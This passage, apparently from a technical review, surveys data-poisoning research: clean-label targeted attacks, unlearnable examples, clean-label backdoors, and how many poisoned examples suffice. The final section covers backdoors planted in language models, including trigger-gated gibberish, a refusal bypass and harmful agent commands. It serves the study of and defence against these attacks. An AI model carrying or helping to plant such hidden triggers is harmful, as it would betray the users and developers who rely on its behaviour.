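Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the gain came just from fixing the weights, whatever their values, by trying nine other sets of fixed weights. The more even sets generally did better, which supports the idea that centring matters. But when the stand-in networks and the victim's network had no training images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring hardly helped.

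### Simulating the victim's training

All these attacks are designed around features that exist before the victim starts training. A developer who trains from scratch begins with random parameters, so there is no feature space to aim at. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the nested problem, in which the attacker chooses poisons according to what training will do with them. They simulated a short stretch of training:

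θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀; D ∪ P)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁; D ∪ P)

Here α is the step size. The attacker computes the loss on the target at θ₂, using the wrong label he wants the model to assign. He backpropagates this loss through both steps to the poisons' pixels, changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeats.

Huang and colleagues simulated only two training steps, although real training takes many thousands. Earlier researchers had simulated between 60 and 200 steps for deep networks, without success. Huang and colleagues argue that numerical errors build up over a long simulation and that the poisons become tailored to one run, while the victim's run will have different random starting values and a different order of examples. So they designed each set of poisons against 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each network from new random values once it had finished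 training.

Huang and colleagues' attack was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisons among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 (ε = 1%), it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. They also tested feature collision on one of those pairs, and it never succeeded at any poisoning rate. In a plot of the features from a fine-tuning experiment, their poisons were far from the target, which may make them harder to catch by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours.

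Because the attacker optimises the outcome directly, he can do more than pull the target into the poisons' own class. In one experiment, poisoned images of birds made all of the trained networks classify a target bird as something else, although this took a poisoning rate of 10%. In principle, a person could similarly submit altered photographs of himself to keep a face-recognition system from recognising him.

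### Matching the gradient

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that one MetaPoison attack takes about 8,900 passes through the training data, and that using it to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method takes less than four hours.

It starts from the easiest dirty-label attack, which is to add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label. In training, that example would act only through its gradient, gₜ. A clean-label attacker cannot add it, but he can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, gₚ, points in the same direction. He minimises

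1 − ⟨gₜ, gₚ⟩ / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖),

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The lengths cancel out because gradients shrink and grow so much during training that no set of poisons could match them throughout. FLIP, the label-only backdoor of the preceding section, is a close relative. There the attacker changes labels to imitate the training step he wants, and here he changes pixels.

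A gradient descent step of size α with training gradient g changes the loss on the target, measured with the wrong label, by about −α⟨gₜ, g⟩, where gₜ is the gradient of that loss. If the angle between gₜ and g is less than 90 degrees and the steps are small, every step the victim takes makes the wrong answer more likely. Geiping and colleagues proved a version of this, but their proof requires the angle to stay below 90 degrees throughout training, and g includes the clean data as well as the poisons. The attacker optimises the angle for only one finished network, so whether the condition holds elsewhere has to be tested. In a network they trained on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training. Without poisons, it turned negative after the first phase.

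If the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best poison would be an exact copy of the target. The bound on pixel changes is therefore the only difference between this attack and the dirty-label attack it imitates. Geiping and colleagues compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, at ε = 1%. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Six-layer network, pixels changed by up to 32 | ResNet-18, pixels changed by up to 16 |
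|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Each figure is based on ten targets, with eight networks per target, and some have standard errors of more than ten percentage points. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the sharp drop in the success of the two feature-based attacks on the deeper network.

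On the full ImageNet, gradient matching made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, with pixel changes of at most 8. The attacker takes all his poisons from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the one whose label he wants the target to get. If the classes are about equal in size, each makes up 0.1% of the data, so about half the images in that class are poisoned. An outsider who posts a few pictures online would struggle to supply that many.

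### The same test for every attack

These success rates come from different networks, datasets and pixel limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues first recreated the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 runs for each. The table shows two of the attacks they examined.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
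|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Pixels changed by at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (as in the original) |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Attacker does not know the architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |
| Normalised and augmented data, standard optimiser | 51% | 12% |

The last row combines several ordinary training practices, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them. (The main text of the paper gives 19% for convex polytope there, against 12% in the detailed results.)

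Feature collision lost most of its effectiveness when the pixel changes had a firm limit. The original attack only penalised large changes, and in Schwarzschild and colleagues' reproduction it turned one cat into an unrecognisable image. A careful annotator would not call that image a cat, so some of the 92% came from poisons that were not clean-label by the definition used here. The mirrored target raises a different problem, because an attacker who wants a camera to misread a real car cannot know exactly which picture the camera will take. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this by aiming at the average features of several views of a car. With five views instead of one, success on unseen angles rose by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without extra poisons.

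Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate ε at 1% while enlarging the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the feature collision attack rose from 46% to 78%. Which attack succeeds more often can therefore depend on dataset size, even at the same poisoning rate.

They then set up a common benchmark with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8. In its transfer-learning test, the victim retrains only the last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. The from-scratch tests use 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 250 among the 100,000 small images in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

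| Attack | Last layer only, network known | Last layer only, network unknown | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Bullseye polytope did better than gradient matching on TinyImageNet, but with 25 runs each, the difference could be chance. Its 44% success rate is still surprising for an attack designed around a fixed feature space, and it shows that such attacks don't always fail as they did on CIFAR-10. The drop from 85% to 8.5% when the network is unknown is probably the most important result for judging the practical risk. Attackers can recover some of that loss by designing the attack against several architectures at once. When Geiping and colleagues did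 this on the from-scratch CIFAR-10 test, average success rose from 30% with one stand-in network to 41% with six.

Even the benchmark may allow the attacker more poisons than is realistic, since its 25 poisons make up a tenth of one class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results, and for most classes the largest source supplied fewer than ten.

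### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate also hides large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to move each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes into each of the nine other classes. They trained eight networks for each of these 900 attacks, at ε = 1%. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

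Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets are hard without running any attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes through the data, checked each network's answer after every pass, and recorded how often it was right:

EPA = (number of correct answers) / (100 × 40).

They call this score ergodic prediction accuracy. An image scores close to 1 if nearly every network classifies it correctly from early in training. It scores lower if its predicted class keeps changing, and it then presumably lies near a boundary that a few poisons can push past it. Among three pictures of cars, the attack succeeded 22% of the time on the one that scored 0.999, 90% on the one that scored 0.68, and 99% on the one that scored 0.03.

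Counting successes can overstate the attack's effect. Clean networks almost always misclassified the last of these cars, so the attacker had little left to do. Across all ten classes, Xu and colleagues found that the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and class. They excluded these pairs from a later analysis but not from the main comparison, where the attack succeeded on 94% of attempts against the 50 lowest-scoring planes and 47% against the 50 highest-scoring ones. The true gap is likely to be somewhat smaller.

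The score works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it reached −0.51 for bullseye polytope. The score does provide information that can't be obtained from a single trained network. In one test, a group of high-scoring planes and a group of lower-scoring planes both had final confidence above 99.8% in the correct class, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring group and 91% on the lower-scoring group.

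Hard targets remain hard even with more poisons. For the ten hardest targets, which had the highest scores, raising ε from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to about 73%. For the ten easiest, which had the lowest scores, the success rate was still 70% at ε = 0.1%.

The score failed to predict which images were vulnerable on TinyImageNet. With one choice of wrong class, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-scoring targets, 84% against medium-scoring targets and only 25% against low-scoring targets, nearly the reverse of the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the clean networks' predictions fluctuate for reasons unrelated to how close an image is to a boundary. Success also varied widely within each group, so part of this ordering may be noise. Either way, a defender could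 not yet rely on the score to find the vulnerable images in a dataset with many small classes.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses, and EPA does not account for this. Xu and colleagues' second measure takes a clean network and finds the smallest single gradient step that would make it give the target the chosen wrong label. A larger step should mean a harder attack. The measure usually ranked the easiest and hardest classes correctly, but it reversed them for cats and horses.

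### Making a whole dataset useless

Clean labels can also serve an indiscriminate attack, but the poisoning rate is then much higher. In the best-known version, which is usually a form of protection, someone who publishes photographs adds faint noise to them so that any network trained on them without permission performs poorly. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) defines the task as choosing noise for the entire training set, within a limit that keeps it invisible, to maximize the trained model's loss on clean images. The poisoning rate is therefore 100%.

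One method chooses noise that brings the training loss close to zero. An example with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so the network learns little from what the picture shows. Another method adds noise that makes a network already trained on clean data misclassify the images, much as in an evasion attack. The method named in the title of Hapuarachchi and Xiong's survey approximates very wide neural networks with a simpler mathematical model, so the owner doesn't have to guess which architecture the unauthorised user will choose.

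Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that for several of these methods, a flat boundary is enough to separate the altered images by class. This suggests that the noise provides a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label perfectly in training but is absent from the clean images the model processes later. Testing for this pattern can also reveal the noise.

A shortcut of this kind works only if nearly all the training images carry the noise. If a large share of a class's photographs are clean, the network can fit them only by learning what the class really looks like, and it can then use that knowledge to classify new images. A targeted attacker does not have this problem, because he needs the network to learn normally from the clean data and misclassify only one image.

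## Does a backdoor need false labels?

A backdoor's trigger is a shortcut, like the noise on unlearnable examples, but the attacker adds it to only a few training images and, after training, to any input he wants misclassified. The network has to learn the trigger from those few images while it learns everything else normally. False labels make this easy, but with true labels the simplest method mostly fails, and attackers have had to find workarounds.

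### A trigger with a false label

In the standard dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds a small sticker to a few images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". Apart from the sticker, these images look like the clean stop signs in the training set, which are labeled "stop". Only the sticker distinguishes the two groups, so training lowers the loss by giving the sticker a large weight towards "speed limit".

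In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a victim who pays someone else to train a network, so the attacker could change the training settings as well as the data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and they tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked with ε at 10%, which is a lot of poison by later standards.

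The researchers then attacked a road-sign detector, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of the stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without the attack and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it, depending on the trigger. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

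In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested an attacker who did not control training, knew neither the model nor the training data, and could only add labelled images to a collection of about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. The attacker added 57 images of faces with purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one chosen person. The trained network then recognised about 90% of faces in those sunglasses as that person. Another attack, which used 115 images with a random pattern blended into the whole image, succeeded 97% of the time. Accuracy on unmodified images stayed close to the 97.8% achieved by a model trained without poisoned images.

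Those 57 poisons are only about 0.01% of the data, but they amount to more than a tenth of the roughly 470 photographs that the collection has of the average person. The choice of trigger also mattered. When Chen and colleagues faded the glasses to 20% opacity in the poisons, 57 poisons were still enough for the larger purple sunglasses, but a large pair with thin black frames worked only 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

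The paper reports a 100% success rate with five poisoned training examples, which were noisy copies of one man's photograph labeled with another person's name. The test inputs were the same photograph and more noisy copies of it. This is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor, because the attacker has no trigger that he could add to a photograph of someone else.

### Why true labels weaken the trigger

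A simple example shows what the false label contributes. Suppose a classifier gives each image a natural score s based on its ordinary content, adds v if the trigger is present, and chooses the target class if the total is positive. Ordinary images of the target class have s = 3 and all others have s = −3, so the trigger makes the classifier choose the target class for those other images once v exceeds 3.

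A dirty-label poison has s = −3 and the target label. Its logistic loss is 3.05 at v = 0 and only 0.05 at v = 6, so training pushes v up strongly. A correctly labelled image of the target class already has a loss of just 0.05 at v = 0. Its initial pull on v is one twentieth as strong and weakens further as v grows.

If the natural scores stay fixed and training also pays a penalty of v²/2, the total loss on k poisons is lowest where

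v = k / (1 + e^(s + v)).

Pushing v past 3 then takes 7 dirty-label poisons. With correct labels, it takes 1,214 ordinary images, 64 images that the classifier is undecided about (s = 0), or 7 that it confidently misclassifies (s = −3). This suggests that a clean-label backdoor, like a targeted clean-label attack, needs images that are hard for the network to classify. We can't read much into the exact numbers, because a real network learns natural features and the trigger at the same time.

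*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested the simple version on CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white pattern to correctly labelled images. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With false labels, 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for a very effective backdoor. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that the simple version required poisoning about 70% of a CIFAR-10 class.

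Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found the attack more effective in *Wicked Oddities*. They put a patch on randomly chosen images of one CIFAR-10 class and got success rates of 31%, 45% and 78% when they poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the class. The three groups used different networks and training settings, and any of these differences could have affected the results. With true labels, the attack clearly needs more poisoned images, but how many more depends on the set-up.

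### Making or finding hard images

Turner and colleagues made their poisons hard to classify before adding the trigger. In the more successful of their two methods, the attacker takes a network that he has already trained and changes the image to raise that network's loss as much as possible:

x′ = the x′ that maximises ℓ(θ; x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

This is an ordinary evasion attack, except that the altered image goes into the training set with its true label y. The researchers chose a limit r at which every image they inspected still matched its label. With 75 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. It had no apparent effect on accuracy on clean images, which was 87% or 92% depending on how they trained the network.

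In their other method, Turner and colleagues used an image generator to blend each picture slightly with one from another class. It worked less well, and they think this is because the blended images were blurry. A blurry image contains little evidence for any class, so the network can fit its label with a small weight on the trigger, but at test time the trigger has to override a sharp image of something else. An adversarially altered image contains evidence for a wrong class, so the network must learn a trigger weight large enough to override it. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, and adding a lot weakened it.

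They also measured the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

An attacker can also look for images that are already hard. Nguyen and colleagues consider a supplier who provides all the images for one class, such as a plant species that grows in only one country, and who never sees the other classes. The supplier uses a public pretrained network to measure each image's average distance from its nearest neighbours in feature space, then puts the trigger on the most unusual images. With 250 poisoned images (5% of the class, ε = 0.5%), this raised the success rate of the patch from 31% to 90%. A wave pattern improved from 50% to 82%, but a blended pattern still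 worked less than half the time, rising from 29% to 48%.

### Poisons that never show the trigger

All these poisoned examples contain the trigger, so a reviewer might notice the same odd patch on dozens of images. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer et al., 2026), a survey of 18 methods, therefore separates attacks that put the trigger into the training data from attacks that do not.

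Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted feature collision for this purpose. The attacker puts the trigger on an image from the source class, the class he wants the network to misread, but keeps this image to himself. He then alters an image t of the target class until its features match those of the secret image s̃:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of z more than 16 (out of 255) away from t.

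As in other feature collisions, retraining the last layer moves the boundary so that the poison z falls on the side of its true label, and many images with the trigger fall on that side too. The attacker repeats this with many secret images and trigger positions so that the backdoor also works on images he has never seen.

Like other feature collisions, the attack weakens when training changes more layers. Accuracy on source images with the trigger rose from 50% when Saha and colleagues retrained one layer to 65% when they retrained three. The attack was also less effective against classifiers with many classes. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 36%.

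*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to attack networks trained from scratch. The poisons imitate the average gradient of many source images with the trigger and the wrong label, rather than the gradient of one mislabelled target. The attacker also chooses the images with the largest gradients as poisons, and retrains a stand-in network on the poisoned data several times while designing them. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 (ε = 1%), matching alone succeeded 34% of the time. Adding retraining raised this to 59%, adding selection instead raised it to 63%, and adding both raised it to 85%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 92.2%.

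In a comparison across three architectures, also at ε = 1%, Sleeper Agent averaged 80% success, while the hidden-trigger and label-consistent attacks each reached about 4%. The comparison puts the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage, because Souri and colleagues faded its trigger to keep every pixel change within 16. Turner and colleagues got an equally faint trigger to work with 300 poisons, but they put it in all four corners so that it would survive the flips and crops of ordinary training.

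Sleeper Agent's success depends partly on knowing the victim's architecture. Poisons designed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other networks. Designing them on several architectures, none of them the victim's, raised the success rate to 54%.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

The triggers described so far are arbitrary, so the network must learn from scratch that a coloured square means "frog". Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger that is easier to learn. Their attacker trains a stand-in network and uses it to design a faint noise pattern that makes that network more likely to assign images to the target class. The attacker then adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled images of that class. This requires images from the target class and some related public images, but none from the victim's other classes.

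On TinyImageNet, the attack poisoned 50 images, which is 0.05% of the training set and a tenth of the target class. The trigger then made the model classify 86% of test images from any class as the target class, compared with 1.7% for earlier clean-label attacks.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives similar advice based on theory. Its conditions for a successful attack are easier to meet if the trigger would already mislead a network trained on clean data and also acts as a shortcut, meaning that a flat boundary could separate the poisoned dataset. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) also uses triggers that already push images towards the target class, and reports that success varied with ε in much the same way for clean and dirty labels.

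A trigger designed like this may also fool a network trained without the poisons, in which case part of the measured success is due to evasion rather than poisoning. Evaluations of such an attack should therefore measure how often the trigger works on a clean network.

### Clean and dirty labels at the same budget

Few experiments compare the two kinds of attacker with the same data, network and number of poisons. Saha and colleagues ran one. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) ran another in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, using real objects as triggers, such as sunglasses on a face or a tennis ball beside a cat. Their dirty-label attacker adds photographs of the source class with the object and labels them as the target class. Their clean-label attacker alters target-class images, which do not show the object, so that their gradient matches that of the mislabelled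 photographs.

The table gives the attack success rate on images of the source class. For the tests by Saha and colleagues, this rate is the share of source images containing the trigger that a two-class network misclassified, and ε is based on an assumed 800 clean images per class. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

| Dataset | Poison count | ε | Attack | Who sets the labels | Success | Clean accuracy |
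|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs, last layer only (Saha and colleagues) | 100 | 5.9% | Trigger, false label | Attacker | 58% | not given separately |
| | 100 | 5.9% | Hidden trigger, true label | Annotator | 56% | 98.2% |
| | 400 | 20% | Trigger, false label | Attacker | 78% | not given separately |
| | 400 | 20% | Hidden trigger, true label | Annotator | 79% | 96.1% |
| Faces, sunglasses (Dao and colleagues) | 30 | 0.29% | Trigger, false label | Attacker | 99.5% | over 99% |
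| | 30 | 0.29% | Trigger, true label | Annotator | 0% | over 99% |
| | 30 | 0.29% | Gradient matching, true label | Annotator | 99.1% | over 99% |
| Animals, tennis ball (Dao and colleagues) | 27 | 0.23% | Trigger, false label | Attacker | 73% | about 93% |
| | 27 | 0.23% | Trigger, true label | Annotator | 0.1% | about 93% |
| | 27 | 0.23% | Gradient matching, true label | Annotator | 75% | about 93% |

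The best clean-label attacks do about as well as the dirty-label ones in these tests, but adding the trigger to correctly labelled images without altering them further fails. Dao and colleagues also tried the label-consistent attack in the same fine-tuning tests, and it never succeeded more than about 1% of the time. They say their own attacks surpass dirty-label ones on the animal images, but the lead is small. With a tennis ball as the trigger, the lead is two points, with standard deviations of four to five points over three runs. With a phone, it is 61.5% to 56.4%. It is still plausible, as they argue, that their attacks have an advantage because about thirty mislabelled photographs show the object in only a few positions and sizes, whereas the altered images can combine information from hundreds of photographs.

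A backdoor with correct labels requires more knowledge and computing time from the attacker. In the experiments by Dao and colleagues, the attacker has the training data, knows the victim's architecture, and owns many photographs of the source class with the object. The dirty-label attacker of Chen and colleagues needed none of this information. Half of the photographs Dao and colleagues used to measure success had also served to design the poisons, which may have inflated the success rate. When they designed the poisons for one architecture and tested them on another, the success rate was between 0% and 2.4%. When they designed them for four architectures at once, it was between 87% and 94% on three of the four and 37% on the last.

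Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare, because researchers define them differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts every triggered test image that the model assigns to the target class as a success. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belonged to that class. With ten equal classes, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% by the first definition and close to 0% by the second. Saha and colleagues, Souri and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues mostly test the trigger on images from a single source class, which is easier than making it work on images from every class. Yasur and colleagues propose a standard reporting format to make such results comparable.

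An attacker who adds the trigger to existing, correctly labelled images can poison at most the whole target class, and poisoning all of it would reveal the attack. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class. Gradient matching can avoid this limit because a poison from any class can contribute to the required gradient. With poisons from all classes, Sleeper Agent succeeded 42% of the time at ε = 1%, about half its usual rate, and 67% of the time at ε = 3%.

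### What a backdoor does to the boundary

In the small model above, ten dirty-label poisons give the trigger a weight of about 3.6. Images without the trigger still change class at a natural score of 0. This threshold drops to −1.8 with a half-strength trigger and to −3.6 with the full trigger, which is below the scores of the other classes. The boundary has tilted along the direction of the trigger, so a small change in that direction can move almost any image into the target class.

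If this picture is right, a stronger trigger at test time should work better than the one in the poisons. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained a network on 115 poisons with a random pattern at 20% opacity. At test time, the pattern succeeded 2% of the time at 10% opacity, 54% at 20% and 97% at 50%. Turner and colleagues also hid a faint trigger in the training data and used a bold one at test time. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked nearly always.

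In the road-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class. The attacker's trigger moves inputs into this region, but other changes to the input can too. A defender who finds and neutralises one trigger may therefore leave the backdoor usable.

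Backdoors vary in how closely an input must match the original trigger. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) measures this by finding the smallest change within the trigger's area that undoes the prediction and averaging it over many images. In the face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues, other glasses never set off the backdoor, but the glasses used as the trigger did, even in some photographs taken almost from the side.

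The claim that little changes elsewhere rests mainly on clean accuracy, which tests the boundary only where ordinary images lie. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by relabeling examples from the sparse region between two classes, where the boundary can move a long way without reaching many clean images.

*Model X-ray* (2024) found that in several backdoored networks, the areas around clean images that belonged to the images' own classes had shrunk noticeably, and the target class had taken over much of the surrounding space. Images with the trigger lay farther from a boundary than clean images did. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes a defence that uses such shortcuts to a target class. The defender plants a backdoor, and an evasion attacker searching for a small change that fools the network tends to find it, which reveals the attack.

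Backdoors can also leave traces in models that describe images in words. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) added noise to clean images so that the models had to guess more. Backdoored models then named the attacker's target word unusually often even without the trigger, which was enough to identify them with more than 90% accuracy. The test was mainly for attacks that change labels.

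## How few poisoned examples are enough?

The number depends mainly on what the attacker wants. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) changed a model's answer for one photograph by adding three poisoned examples to a training set of 3 million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) needed about 100 pictures to make an image generator draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 500,000 documents for a backdoor that had to survive several later stages of training.

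The table lists these budgets alongside some from earlier sections. For language models, ε is the share of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their training text has no separate label, so the label column is empty for them.

| Goal | Model and training data | Poison count | ε | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image misread | Image-caption model, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 | 0.0001% | False | 40% success |
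| One image misread | ResNet-18, ImageNet (Geiping and colleagues) | about 640 | 0.05% | True | 80% success |
| Backdoor | Face recognition, 600,000 photographs (Chen and colleagues) | 57 | 0.01% | False | about 90% success |
| Backdoor | TinyImageNet, 100,000 images (Zeng and colleagues) | 50 | 0.05% | True | 86% success |
| Backdoor | Image-caption model, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 | 0.01% | False | 50% success |
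| Backdoor: gibberish | Language model, 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 0.00016% | – | Worked; 100 poisons failed |
| Backdoor: harmful command | Language model, 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 0.1% | – | 92.7% success within 32 tries |
| One word drawn wrongly | Image generator, 1 million pairs (Shan and colleagues) | 500 | 0.05% | False | 77–82% success |
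| One word drawn wrongly | Image generator, 1 million pairs (Shan and colleagues) | 200 | 0.02% | True | over 84% success |
| Lower accuracy | Logistic regression, spam data (Costa and colleagues) | 5 per 100 clean | 4.8% | Fixed in advance | Accuracy down 26 points |
| Lower accuracy | Support vector machine, 500 examples (Xiao and colleagues) | 100 | 20% | False | Error near 50% |

### 250 documents in a language model

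Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

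The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

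The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked about equally well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

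The true minimum may be lower than 250, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. The number also applies to one simple behaviour, which they chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Other behaviours, other counts

The same researchers tested a subtler behaviour by teaching a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved during training and published. Varying ε from 0.1% to 5% made little difference between runs that had processed the same number of poisons. The amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered either. All three copies they tested learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisons, although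 the last copy had processed four times as much clean text as the first.

Each of those batches held 1,024 text sequences, so four of them contained about 4,100 poisons, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that the poisons were packed so densely, since attacks with more poisons per batch needed more in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch gives only one update however many poisons it holds. They expect the effect to matter little in a real attack on a huge dataset, where few poisons would share a batch.

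They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisons this took. With k poisons among n examples, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

By this formula, the hundredfold larger dataset needs only about three more poisons for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same measurements. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisons gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the size of the dataset. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisons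 needed from 20 to 90.

In the Llama experiments, though, only the amount of harmless data grew independently of the number of poisons. For every poison, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so the number of clean examples most like the poisons always equaled the number of poisons.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding similar clean examples can make the same poisons stronger. They fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 poisons, each an image of a digit from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7". When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this share to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%. The clean images of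 0 to 4 presumably strengthened the poisons because they showed that the label "7" went with the patch and not with those digits.

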